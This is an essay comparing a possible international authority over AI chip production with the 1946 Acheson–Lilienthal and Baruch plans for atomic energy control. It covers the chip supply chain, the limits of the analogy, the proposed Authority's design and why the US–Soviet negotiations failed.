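# International ownership of AI chip plants: the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans as a model

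## Bomb material, AI chips and the idea of owning their production

In 1946 the United States asked whether an international body could own the factories needed for the atomic bomb, a technology considered too dangerous to leave to rivalry between nations. Some researchers now ask the same about artificial intelligence (AI), which depends on factories that make the specialised processors used to train and run the most capable models. No international authority for chip plants exists. If one did, it would own or operate plants that in late 2026 belong to a handful of companies, most of them in East Asia.

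The American proposal began as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants behind it. The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own every mine and plant that could be used to make a bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch took an amended version to the United Nations, where it failed. Writers on AI have often returned to the episode. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history, and one of them, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revives the 1946 idea of international control.

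How well the precedent fits depends first on what it physically takes to make a bomb and to train a model.

### Uranium, enrichment and plutonium

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, a substance whose atoms split when struck by neutrons and release more neutrons, which split further atoms in a chain reaction. Making it always requires uranium, the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 did not expect further discoveries to change that. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can also yield a fissile material (uranium-233), but only in a process that already contains a fair amount of uranium. The report admitted that protection against misuse would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron had worked as well as uranium.

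Enrichment is one of two routes from uranium ore to a bomb. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are so alike chemically and physically that separating them is slow and expensive. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) calls this step the main barrier to making weapons uranium. An ordinary power reactor runs on uranium containing 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want 90 per cent or more.

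A first-generation bomb takes about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. At 90 per cent enrichment, that includes 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. A tonne of natural uranium contains only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, so even a plant that recovered all of it would need more than three tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb. Real plants need more because they leave some of the uranium-235 behind.

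The other way to get bomb material is to make plutonium in a reactor. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but uranium-238 turns into it after absorbing a neutron, and a reactor supplies plenty of neutrons. Operators then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. But the used fuel is highly radioactive, so the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

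Most of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went to the sites that made bomb material. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) breaks down the nearly $1.9 billion spent up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the enrichment plants, took 63 per cent, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. These figures suggest that the bomb did not rest on what the Acheson–Lilienthal Report calls "a few simple, static secrets", as many people in 1945 assumed it did.

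Much of the physics was already public. In the *Franck Report* (1945), a group of the project's own scientists told the secretary of war that the fundamental facts were common knowledge and that Russian researchers could retrace the American steps within a few years. According to the letter that accompanied the 1946 report, disclosing the information then under discussion might take as much as a year off a capable nation's five-year effort. Wellerstein argues that the German programme was never close to a bomb, whatever its physicists understood, because it never reached industrial production.

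Wellerstein counts the metallurgy, chemistry and engineering know-how among the really hard parts of making a bomb, and official American accounts left those out. The bottleneck was the material together with the skill to run the plants that made it, so controlling the material looked promising. The Franck Report suggested that the simplest method would be to ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for large-scale production, and it accepted that this would also rule out nuclear power.

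### From a chip design to a data centre

The AI counterpart of bomb material is the accelerator, a finished unit of processor and memory built to train or run AI models. Making one takes several industries, and only a few firms can do each step.

AI chip production starts with design, where Nvidia leads. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design accelerators. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how Broadcom helps large data-centre operators design their own. Most of these companies have no chip factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Nearly all of them use Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

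The design then becomes a set of photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Large chipmakers consider the most advanced masks too sensitive or too important to outsource. TrendForce (2025) reported that when Samsung began buying masks from outside suppliers in 2025, it outsourced only the simpler ones and concentrated its own staff on the most advanced. Some independent suppliers, including Japan's Tekscend, also make advanced masks. Mask technology is still changing, and in September 2026 TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML announced a joint effort to move the industry from six-inch to twelve-inch masks.

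The fab, or factory, then builds the chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the mask's pattern onto it, etch away what the pattern exposes, add new material and repeat the process for each layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and a single one can weigh 165 tons. TSMC runs most of the fabs that matter for AI, mainly in Taiwan. Samsung has recently entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, and Intel is looking for outside customers. The share of chips on a wafer that work, called the yield, largely determines how much each working chip costs.

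A processor is of little use to a large model unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory delivers data quickly because its chips are stacked, which lets them sit right beside the processor. Three companies supply it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, says it is the most expensive component in the finished unit.

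The memory then returns to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does nearly nine-tenths of this work, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints* that it takes roughly 16 weeks to go from making the processor to shipping the accelerator.

Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle the next stage of production, and the accelerators then go to data centres, many of which belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One accelerator draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously, and frontier projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Huawei, one of the five, relied on a separate Chinese manufacturing chain that developed after US export controls restricted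 its access to TSMC.

### What chips and uranium have in common

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the parallel. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but computing power, or compute, comes from physical chips. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, an inspector can count them, and a large cluster of them is hard to hide because of the electricity it uses. Together with the small number of suppliers, these features make compute look like uranium, a scarce physical input that is difficult to produce and that anyone with dangerous ambitions must obtain.

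Their diagram pairs chips with yellowcake, the concentrate that miners produce from uranium ore, and pairs training a model with enrichment. A footnote corrects the first pairing, since a chip does the processing rather than undergoing it. A chip is therefore like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium in modern plants, and a data centre is like the enrichment plant. By extension, a fab is like a factory that builds centrifuges. The 1946 planners wanted international ownership of the enrichment plants themselves, whereas an owner of fabs would be further removed from the dangerous activity. It could decide who receives the chips, but they would keep working after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that a leading chip is still training frontier models a median of 3.9 years after its release.

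Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate their nuclear export rules, keeps a list of sensitive goods, each with between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. This is good evidence against the view that chips are already too widespread to control. It is less useful as a comparison with 1946, because the nuclear industry has had eighty years to spread since then. When Acheson and Lilienthal's group wrote, one government owned all the plants making bomb material on a large scale.

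### Where the likeness gives out

A 1946 definition of uranium still holds because uranium is an element, but chipmakers keep replacing their accelerators. Epoch AI finds that raw performance per chip has grown by about 1.6 times a year since 2015, which compounds to roughly a hundredfold in a decade. Rules that covered only one year's chips would soon apply only to obsolete ones. The 1946 consultants faced a milder version of this problem. Their report warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would shift, but the raw material on which they based their plan would never change.

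The planners also believed that geology would help them, because rich uranium ore seemed to form only under very special conditions, which limited the areas that anyone would have to watch. No comparable natural limit keeps fabs in Taiwan. Akimitsu reaches a similar conclusion about the minerals further up the supply chain. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, but gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so the concentration comes from where people built refineries. With enough money and time, others could build refineries and fabs elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats the chip supply chain as narrow enough to monitor, but acknowledges that China already makes some notable AI chips domestically.

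Uranium had little commercial use in 1946, so a government could surrender its supply without much disturbing the economy. Leading-edge fabs, by contrast, make the processors in phones and ordinary computers as well as AI chips. AI chips took up a relatively small share of the world's most advanced wafers through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, though Epoch expects the share to rise. A chip authority that took over those fabs would therefore also supply a large part of the electronics industry.

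*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) takes the point about civilian use further. It argues that AI lacks the hard line between peaceful and military work that nuclear technology has, since the system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The paper is right about AI but overstates how clear the line is for nuclear technology. As the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, the owner of a commercial enrichment plant can reconfigure it to make bomb material. The consultants of 1946 saw the same ambiguity in the plants of their day, which was one reason they wanted to take such plants out of national hands.

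Bomb material and AI chips also differ in who owns their production. The US government had paid for Oak Ridge and Hanford and could offer them to an international body without buying out shareholders. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers are private companies with investors and customers worldwide. Most developers who use the chips are also private. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models from firms in 2023 and two from governments.

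Control of chip production can slow the making of new AI models but does little to limit the use of a model that has already leaked. This limit worries Sastry and colleagues most, and it has no nuclear counterpart. A thief with a bomb design still has to find the uranium, whereas someone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can skip the training and run the model with far less compute. Chips are also harder than uranium to detect at a border, because they give off no radiation.

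Belfield and Sastry's group defend the analogy, with these reservations, because both technologies have a physical bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero doubt it because they think AI is too general and too widespread for nuclear-style controls, though they too concede that compute is the one part a government can restrict. Hatz argues that much of this dispute misses how people use the comparison. Nuclear history can supply a vocabulary, a warning or a way to make radical ideas acceptable to discuss, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be much alike. That seems right for most of the 43 works in her review. A plan to copy the Authority depends on a closer likeness, because it would borrow the 1946 plan's institutional design as well as its ambition, and that design suited a single unchanging element that hardly anyone else wanted.

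## How the Atomic Development Authority was meant to work

Five consultants designed the Authority in about seven weeks. The United Nations was about to set up an Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), and in January 1946 James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, asked a committee under Acheson to study what controls and safeguards the American delegate to it should seek. The committee included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and two leading wartime science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. At its first meeting, the committee decided that the UNAEC would expect a plan from the United States, and on 23 January it appointed a board of consultants to help produce one.

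Lilienthal, the chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, and Charles Thomas and Harry Winne were vice-presidents of Monsanto and General Electric. The fifth member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. Four of the five came from large operating enterprises, which may be one reason the group proposed creating a new one.

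Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) write at the start of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they first expected only to list the options, with the strengths and limits of each, and to recommend nothing. After a month of study, including visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, they agreed on the essentials of a single plan.

It is hard to tell how much of that plan was Oppenheimer's, because the text presents its findings as unanimous. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, credits him with taking the lead in proposing the Authority. Other evidence supports this. He belonged to the panel that wrote an unpublished survey of peaceful uses that the consultants relied on. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, also quotes a 1948 article in which he recalled that control had always seemed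 possible only through close working collaboration among people of many nationalities.

Byrnes made the report public on 28 March 1946. He offered it as a basis for discussion and not as American policy.

### What counted as dangerous

The consultants wanted the Authority to own only the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists three problems that any bomb-maker must solve: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material of sufficient quality and quantity, and making a weapon from the result. It classes an activity as dangerous if its installations solve any one of these problems, either as built or after subtle alterations. A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous, although nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone. So did a reactor that could make bomb material after fairly minor changes to its operation.

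The consultants judged a plant by what it could physically do, whatever its owner intended. An installation that used fissile material was safe if it held too little for a bomb, the material was denatured (mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it harder to use in a weapon), and the installation did not make large amounts of new bomb material. Small quantities or denaturing alone might be enough if the Authority supervised the site. The consultants used this test to classify the atomic activities that existed in 1946.

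| Activity | Class | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in science, medicine and technology | Safe | No need for limits |
| Small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials | Safe | Denatured fuel and low power |
| Large power reactors | Safe, but marginal | Denatured fuel, no uranium or thorium to turn into new bomb material, some supervision |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
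| Enrichment by any method then known | Dangerous | Makes bomb material |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Makes bomb material |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads to the weapon itself |

The large power reactors were the hardest case. A government that wanted to turn one to military use would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste and denaturant from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. The consultants thought this might take two or three years and yield only a small number of bombs, so they were willing to leave such reactors in national or private hands.

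The fuel for these reactors, however, had to come from dangerous plants, some of which were plutonium reactors that would also generate power. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. If atomic power grew large, about half of it would belong to the international monopoly and about half might be open to competition. If denaturing failed as a safeguard, much of the competitive half would become dangerous too.

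### What the Authority would own and do

The Authority's first task would be to bring the world's uranium and thorium under its complete control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that it own these metals, or control them through leases, wherever they occurred in useful quantities. The Authority would do all the mining and run the refineries that turned ore into metal or salt. It would also own the stockpiles, sell by-products such as vanadium and radium, and supply the few existing commercial users of uranium and thorium.

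The Authority would also survey the world's uranium and thorium deposits continuously and look for ways to recover the metals from poorer sources. Its geologists would need access to many countries to do this. The consultants hoped the surveys would gradually rule out more territory, but they wanted the Authority to keep a permanent right to return to any region in light of new knowledge.

The Authority would also own and run enrichment plants and plutonium reactors like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which the consultants thought might be the most dangerous operations of all. The Hanford reactors ran at too low a temperature to generate electricity, so one of the Authority's first research tasks would be to design plutonium reactors that could. It might then hand over the electricity at the plant and let the host country decide how to distribute it.

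The Authority would also have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. The consultants thought this research might have some peaceful by-products, but its main purpose was to ensure that the Authority knew more about bombs than any government did. It would then be the first to learn if, for example, some material other than uranium or thorium became dangerous.

Safe activities would remain in national or private hands under licence. The Authority would keep title to the fissile material it made and lease it out in denatured form, so it could set conditions on its use and send people to visit. Someone who wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval and advice, then receive a licence to build it and a lease on the fuel. The consultants expected national governments to arrange these deals so the Authority would not have to negotiate with private groups. They judged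 that even a dozen or more such reactors in one country would make too little material to matter.

Power reactors needed stricter terms. The Authority would review each design, and perhaps inspect the construction, to make sure that the owner could not easily convert the reactor to make weapons material. The reactor should have no place to insert uranium or thorium, for instance, and the Authority might require structural parts of iron or lead that nobody could remove.

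Most inspection would take place in the course of this other work. The consultants had concluded that inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries, and they planned systematic, large-scale inspection only for raw materials. The Authority's engineers would often visit licensed power reactors, mainly to give technical help, and would see what was happening there. Because the Authority designed its own operations, it could also make them easy to audit. It might leave a uranium deposit alone because the output would be hard to account for, or choose an enrichment method because it was easier to control.

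Exclusive ownership would also make violations easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation in itself. Inspectors would not have to trace where each mine's uranium went, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes.

Secret sites that the Authority had no right to enter were a harder problem. The consultants suggested that it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. They admitted that the idea raised many questions, and they did not explain what would happen if the government refused. Wu reports that Conant and Groves, two of the consultants' sponsors, thought the original draft played down inspection too much. Lilienthal readily made changes, but the tone on inspection remained negative.

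### Why the monopoly was to stay narrow

The consultants rejected a complete monopoly, although it would have been simpler to define, because they thought it would disrupt American industry and irritate people until they stopped supporting the security plan. It would also bring back some of the suspicion and deceit that the consultants expected from a system of inspection alone.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report also gave a scientific reason for leaving safe work open to others. Much of the most promising work, especially research, was considered safe. Competition in this work would keep the Authority's experts in contact with outsiders and help prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding". The report even recommended actively encouraging countries to make their own radioactive isotopes, although the Authority could produce them in its own reactors.

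The line would also move as the technology changed. Someone might find a way to use denatured material in a bomb, and enrichment plants, which were then huge and used enormous amounts of power, might become smaller and more efficient. The consultants wrote that an agency unqualified to re-examine the line would deserve no confidence. This was another reason to give the Authority its own laboratories and plants, since an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind the people it was watching.

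The Acheson–Lilienthal report did not settle who would move the line between safe and dangerous activities. Some changes might need the approval of individual nations, others only that of a United Nations organ, and the Authority might make the rest by itself. The report also did not explain how the Authority could take back an activity it had classed as safe after countries had built industries around it.

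### Staff, oversight and unfinished business

The consultants left the Authority's legal form open. It could be a United Nations commission or an international corporation, as long as its charter let it own and lease property and run whatever operations it needed. It would recruit its geologists, engineers, physicists and administrators internationally, with attention to the balance of nationalities. The consultants expected a growing industry to attract better people than a police force could, and contrasted the airlines' young, able staff with the squads that had enforced Prohibition.

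*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that an organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council itself, should supervise the Authority much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget supervised American agencies. Governments would also stay informed through their nationals on the staff and through regular dealings over licences. The consultants thought any difficulties with these arrangements could be overcome. But each of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto its decisions, and the consultants did not discuss how a veto would affect the Authority.

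The consultants left several economic questions to the charter's drafters: how to finance the Authority at the start, compensate the owners of what it took over, choose which mines to work when it did not need them all, and price its electricity. The location of dangerous plants would depend on the strategic balance among countries. For safe power plants, the consultants sketched a more commercial method in which interested countries would bid against one another. Countries with few alternatives, such as coal or water power, would bid higher, so the plants would tend to go where they were most useful.

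The Authority would take over in stages. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants expected both adopting the plan and putting it into operation to take considerable time. Acheson's committee outlined a sequence in which the Authority would start with raw materials, move on to industrial production and finally take control of explosives. The United States would release its technical information in step with that sequence. It would have to stop making bombs at some point, but the committee left the United States to decide the date later.

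### What Baruch changed

Baruch presented the American proposal to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps much of the consultants' design. The Authority would still have the sole right to study atomic explosives, recruit internationally, spread its plants around the world and keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous work.

The consultants wanted the Authority to own and run the dangerous plants. Baruch, however, made ownership optional in places, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. For plants that made fissile material in dangerous quantities, he required the Authority to have complete managerial control of production and to own the product, but not necessarily the plant. On similar terms, a chip authority could run a fab and own its chips while the company kept the building and the machines.

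Baruch loosened the plan for mines still further. The consultants had wanted the Authority to mine all uranium and thorium itself. Baruch proposed to bring supplies under its "dominion", with controls that would vary with the geology and economics of each type of deposit.

Wu traces the change to Baruch's advisers and to mining interests. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the delegation, doubted that anyone could manage all the world's sources. A mining executive warned Baruch that international administration would upset wages and be very hard to run. John Hancock, another member of the delegation, argued that a country would never give up mines that produced uranium only as a by-product of something more important to its economy. Later prospecting partly supported Searls's doubts by finding uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

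An American memorandum that July clarified the new position, under which the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium mined, but countries could keep their mines, subject to its controls. At the end of the year, the UNAEC's first report also did not treat international ownership of mines, or of ore still in the ground, as mandatory. The Department of Energy overlooks this retreat from ownership when it describes enforcement as Baruch's "one major change".

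Baruch was stricter than the consultants about the activities they had considered safe. They wanted moderate controls and active encouragement of national work, while he wanted the Authority to have power to "control, inspect, and license" all other atomic activities. He said that national atomic agencies should be subordinate to the Authority as far as its work required. He would open power production to nations only "to some extent", and he warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

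The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 already included mandatory inspection of nuclear sites, although Los Alamos National Laboratory states that Baruch added it. The Authority would have had a permanent right to resurvey any region for ore, and its licences and leases would have given inspectors access to plants that used its material. Baruch demanded access in more general terms. He wanted the Authority's representatives to have assured entry and exit, and he did not repeat the suggestion that the Authority should first go to a court about suspected secret sites.

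Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs, and dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty, only once an effective control system was operating and the agreement provided for punishing violations. The Authority would then have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Punishment was the largest addition. The consultants had written about danger signals that would give other countries time to act, but they had proposed no penalties. Baruch wanted the agreement to fix penalties for five offences:

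- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant it had licensed
- wilfully interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Baruch specified the offences but not the penalties, although *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, says he set specific ones. He proposed that the penalties be as serious as the nations wished and as immediate and certain as possible, and added that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible on the principles applied to German leaders at Nuremberg.

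Under the United Nations Charter, all five great powers had to agree to any punishment, so any one of them could have blocked its own. Baruch said in his speech that there must be no veto to protect countries that broke their promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes. Los Alamos extends this to inspections, but the speech connects the veto only with punishment. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch held that a simple majority should decide such cases, but in the speech he did not say how many votes it would take to punish a great power.

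## Why no agreement was reached, 1946 to 1949

The disputes over stages and the veto, which took up most of the negotiation, began before Baruch was involved. In December 1945 Byrnes went to Moscow to propose a United Nations atomic commission to the Soviet and British foreign ministers. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet side put the subject last on a long agenda and accepted the proposal with one change. On matters affecting security, the commission would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where most members leaned towards the United States. Byrnes had left key passages about stages out of the American text. This upset Truman, and Byrnes later had to restore them.

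*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, describes how relations worsened in February and March 1946. News broke of a Soviet spy ring, George Kennan of the American embassy in Moscow sent a long telegram arguing against cooperation, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

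On 17 March, the day Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes, Truman asked Baruch, who was 75, to lead the negotiations. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, but soon regretted the appointment. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he chose as advisers friends and associates who knew little about atomic matters.

### Gromyko's answer

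On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a treaty whose members would promise never to make or use atomic weapons. They would also destroy any they had, which only the United States did, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Breaking the treaty would be a crime against humanity, which each country would punish under its own laws. The Security Council would oversee two committees, one to organise the exchange of atomic information and the other to see that countries kept to the treaty. The veto and national ownership of mines and plants would remain.

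Other delegates asked what would happen to a government that broke the treaty. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, Gromyko repeated that nations would punish violators within their own borders. Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands answered by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. Later that month, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, also in Papers Past, Gromyko said that his critics had misread him and that the Security Council would also take international action, including sanctions if necessary. This was an improvement, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself. Gromyko added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace.

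Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Soviet government never expected the United States to accept this proposal, and that it wanted propaganda value and perhaps some information about the American programme. Baruch's team did not want to reject the proposal openly so early in the talks, so it told newspapers anonymously that the United States could not accept it.

### Who would give up what, and when

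*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only the first stage, control of raw materials. It left most of the remaining schedule to negotiation because the consultants thought the schedule would affect whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work. The table shows what each of the two countries would have given up at each stage.

| Stage | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up |
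|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UNAEC | Some theoretical secrets, with almost no practical know-how | Nothing |
| The Authority takes control of raw materials | Its knowledge of uranium and thorium, and control of its supplies | The same, including secret information about its deposits, and access to its territory |
| The Authority takes over production | Oak Ridge, Hanford, the know-how to run them and the stocks of fissile material | Any such plants it had built by then |
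| The Authority takes over work on explosives | Los Alamos and the bombs | Any weapons work of its own |

The United States could have abandoned the process after the second stage with its bombs and plants intact, when the Soviet Union would already have opened its territory to surveyors. The Acheson–Lilienthal report reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

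Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice-president, made this objection in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe. The Soviet Union, Wallace wrote, had only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got, and they did not know how much uranium and thorium it had. The American cards were far stronger and included a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases over half the globe. Yet the United States was asking Moscow to show both its cards at once, after which the Americans would decide whether to go on playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, similarly asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

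Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Wallace and call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto". They go slightly too far when they write that the United States would not have reciprocated at the survey stage. The consultants wanted every member to share what it knew about raw materials, and suggested that the Authority might start keeping accounts at the American production plants in its earliest days. But equal duties would have hurt the Soviet Union more, because the United States had already described its programme in the Smyth Report, an official account published in August 1945, while the Soviet Union still depended on secrecy to protect a programme that had not yet produced a bomb.

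Gromyko's proposed sequence was just as one-sided, but in the Soviet Union's favor. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs within three months, before there was any system to check whether another country was building one. They had also sent most of their wartime army home and were counting on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe.

Gromyko defended putting the ban before the control system in February 1947, according to the UN Security Council's *Official Records* of its 106th meeting (1947). He argued that a full control system would take a long time to design even if all went well, and that countries could ban the bomb at once without interrupting that work. He said that since they had banned poison gas in war, they should be able to ban a weapon even more dangerous to civilians. The comparison was weak because the gas agreement prohibited use and did not require anyone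 to find out who had stocks. A promise to destroy every atomic bomb was worth little to the United States unless it could check that other countries were not making them.

*Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), an abridged text of the letter, proposes a treaty that would set out a definite sequence of events. Wallace thought this would suit the Russians, who insisted on a visible return for every concession. The letter reached the newspapers on 18 September, and two days later Truman demanded Wallace's resignation. The notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* record that Baruch and Wallace continued to quarrel in public. Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse.

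The two men were closer on this point than their dispute suggests. By December the American side also wanted the treaty to specify the steps, but it wanted the UNAEC to decide when each one was complete. Ten of the UNAEC's twelve members would vote with the United States that month, so Moscow had little reason to trust the commission's decisions.

### The veto

Gromyko objected that Baruch's ban on vetoing punishments would undermine the Security Council and contradict the United Nations Charter. The veto had practical value for the Soviet Union because the United States and its allies dominated the Council. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any international control organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

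The disagreement was narrower than it sounded, because the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto over what the Security Council did about a violation, not to gain one over every inspection. In Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a reporter's account of the final session, Gromyko calls it "indisputable" that the control body and its inspectors should follow their own rules and decide by majority where appropriate. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had accepted this during the autumn.

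Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought that even this veto hardly mattered. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would already have collapsed, and only the threat of war would be strong enough to stop that power. Other countries could make that threat without the Security Council's permission. Wallace likewise argued that once a country had violated the treaty, the remaining members would be free to take any action they thought necessary, including war.

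The argument is convincing for a Soviet or American violation. It is less convincing for milder penalties, such as trade sanctions. The Security Council could make these binding on every member only if no great power objected, and a great power could also have used its veto to protect a smaller ally from them. But these cases were not the main concern in 1946, and the UNAEC's report acknowledged that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the Charter.

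Baruch made the veto the centre of his campaign. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he could hardly compromise on it later because he had so strongly stressed its importance to the American public and political leaders.

### The vote and the deadlock

The Soviet position moved a little in the autumn of 1946, according to documents from Stalin's archive that David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Skobeltsyn urged his government to give up its "passive defense", because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked Baruch's plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. But in November he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection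 bodies, under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed.

The Department of Energy therefore overstates the case when it writes that neither side showed the least inclination to alter its position, but neither did give way on the main issues. In October, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection.

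On 5 December Baruch put forward the recommendations he wanted in the UNAEC's first report. Nine days later the General Assembly unanimously called for a ban on atomic weapons and a system of control and inspection. Each side could find support for its position in that resolution. Gromyko stopped taking part in the UNAEC's debates on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the proposals.

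The UNAEC adopted the majority's report on 30 December 1946. Kihss gives the vote as ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Dutch delegate had suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses to show how much the members agreed on, but he did not press the idea. No member had a veto in the UNAEC, but the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the December vote in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy dates it to 31 December.

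Baruch left office on 4 January 1947. In February Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and meant to give one country a monopoly in atomic energy production. In March the Council asked the UNAEC for a second report. By the middle of the year even Oppenheimer had lost hope, and he asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the negotiations.

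The talks continued without him. The United States later proposed that the UNAEC suspend its work, and most members agreed. In the Security Council, the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, objected that this would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on banning the bomb. In November 1948 the Soviet delegation received a draft directive on how to answer a new proposal for atomic production quotas. It was to reply that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons, which was essentially Gromyko's position of June 1946.

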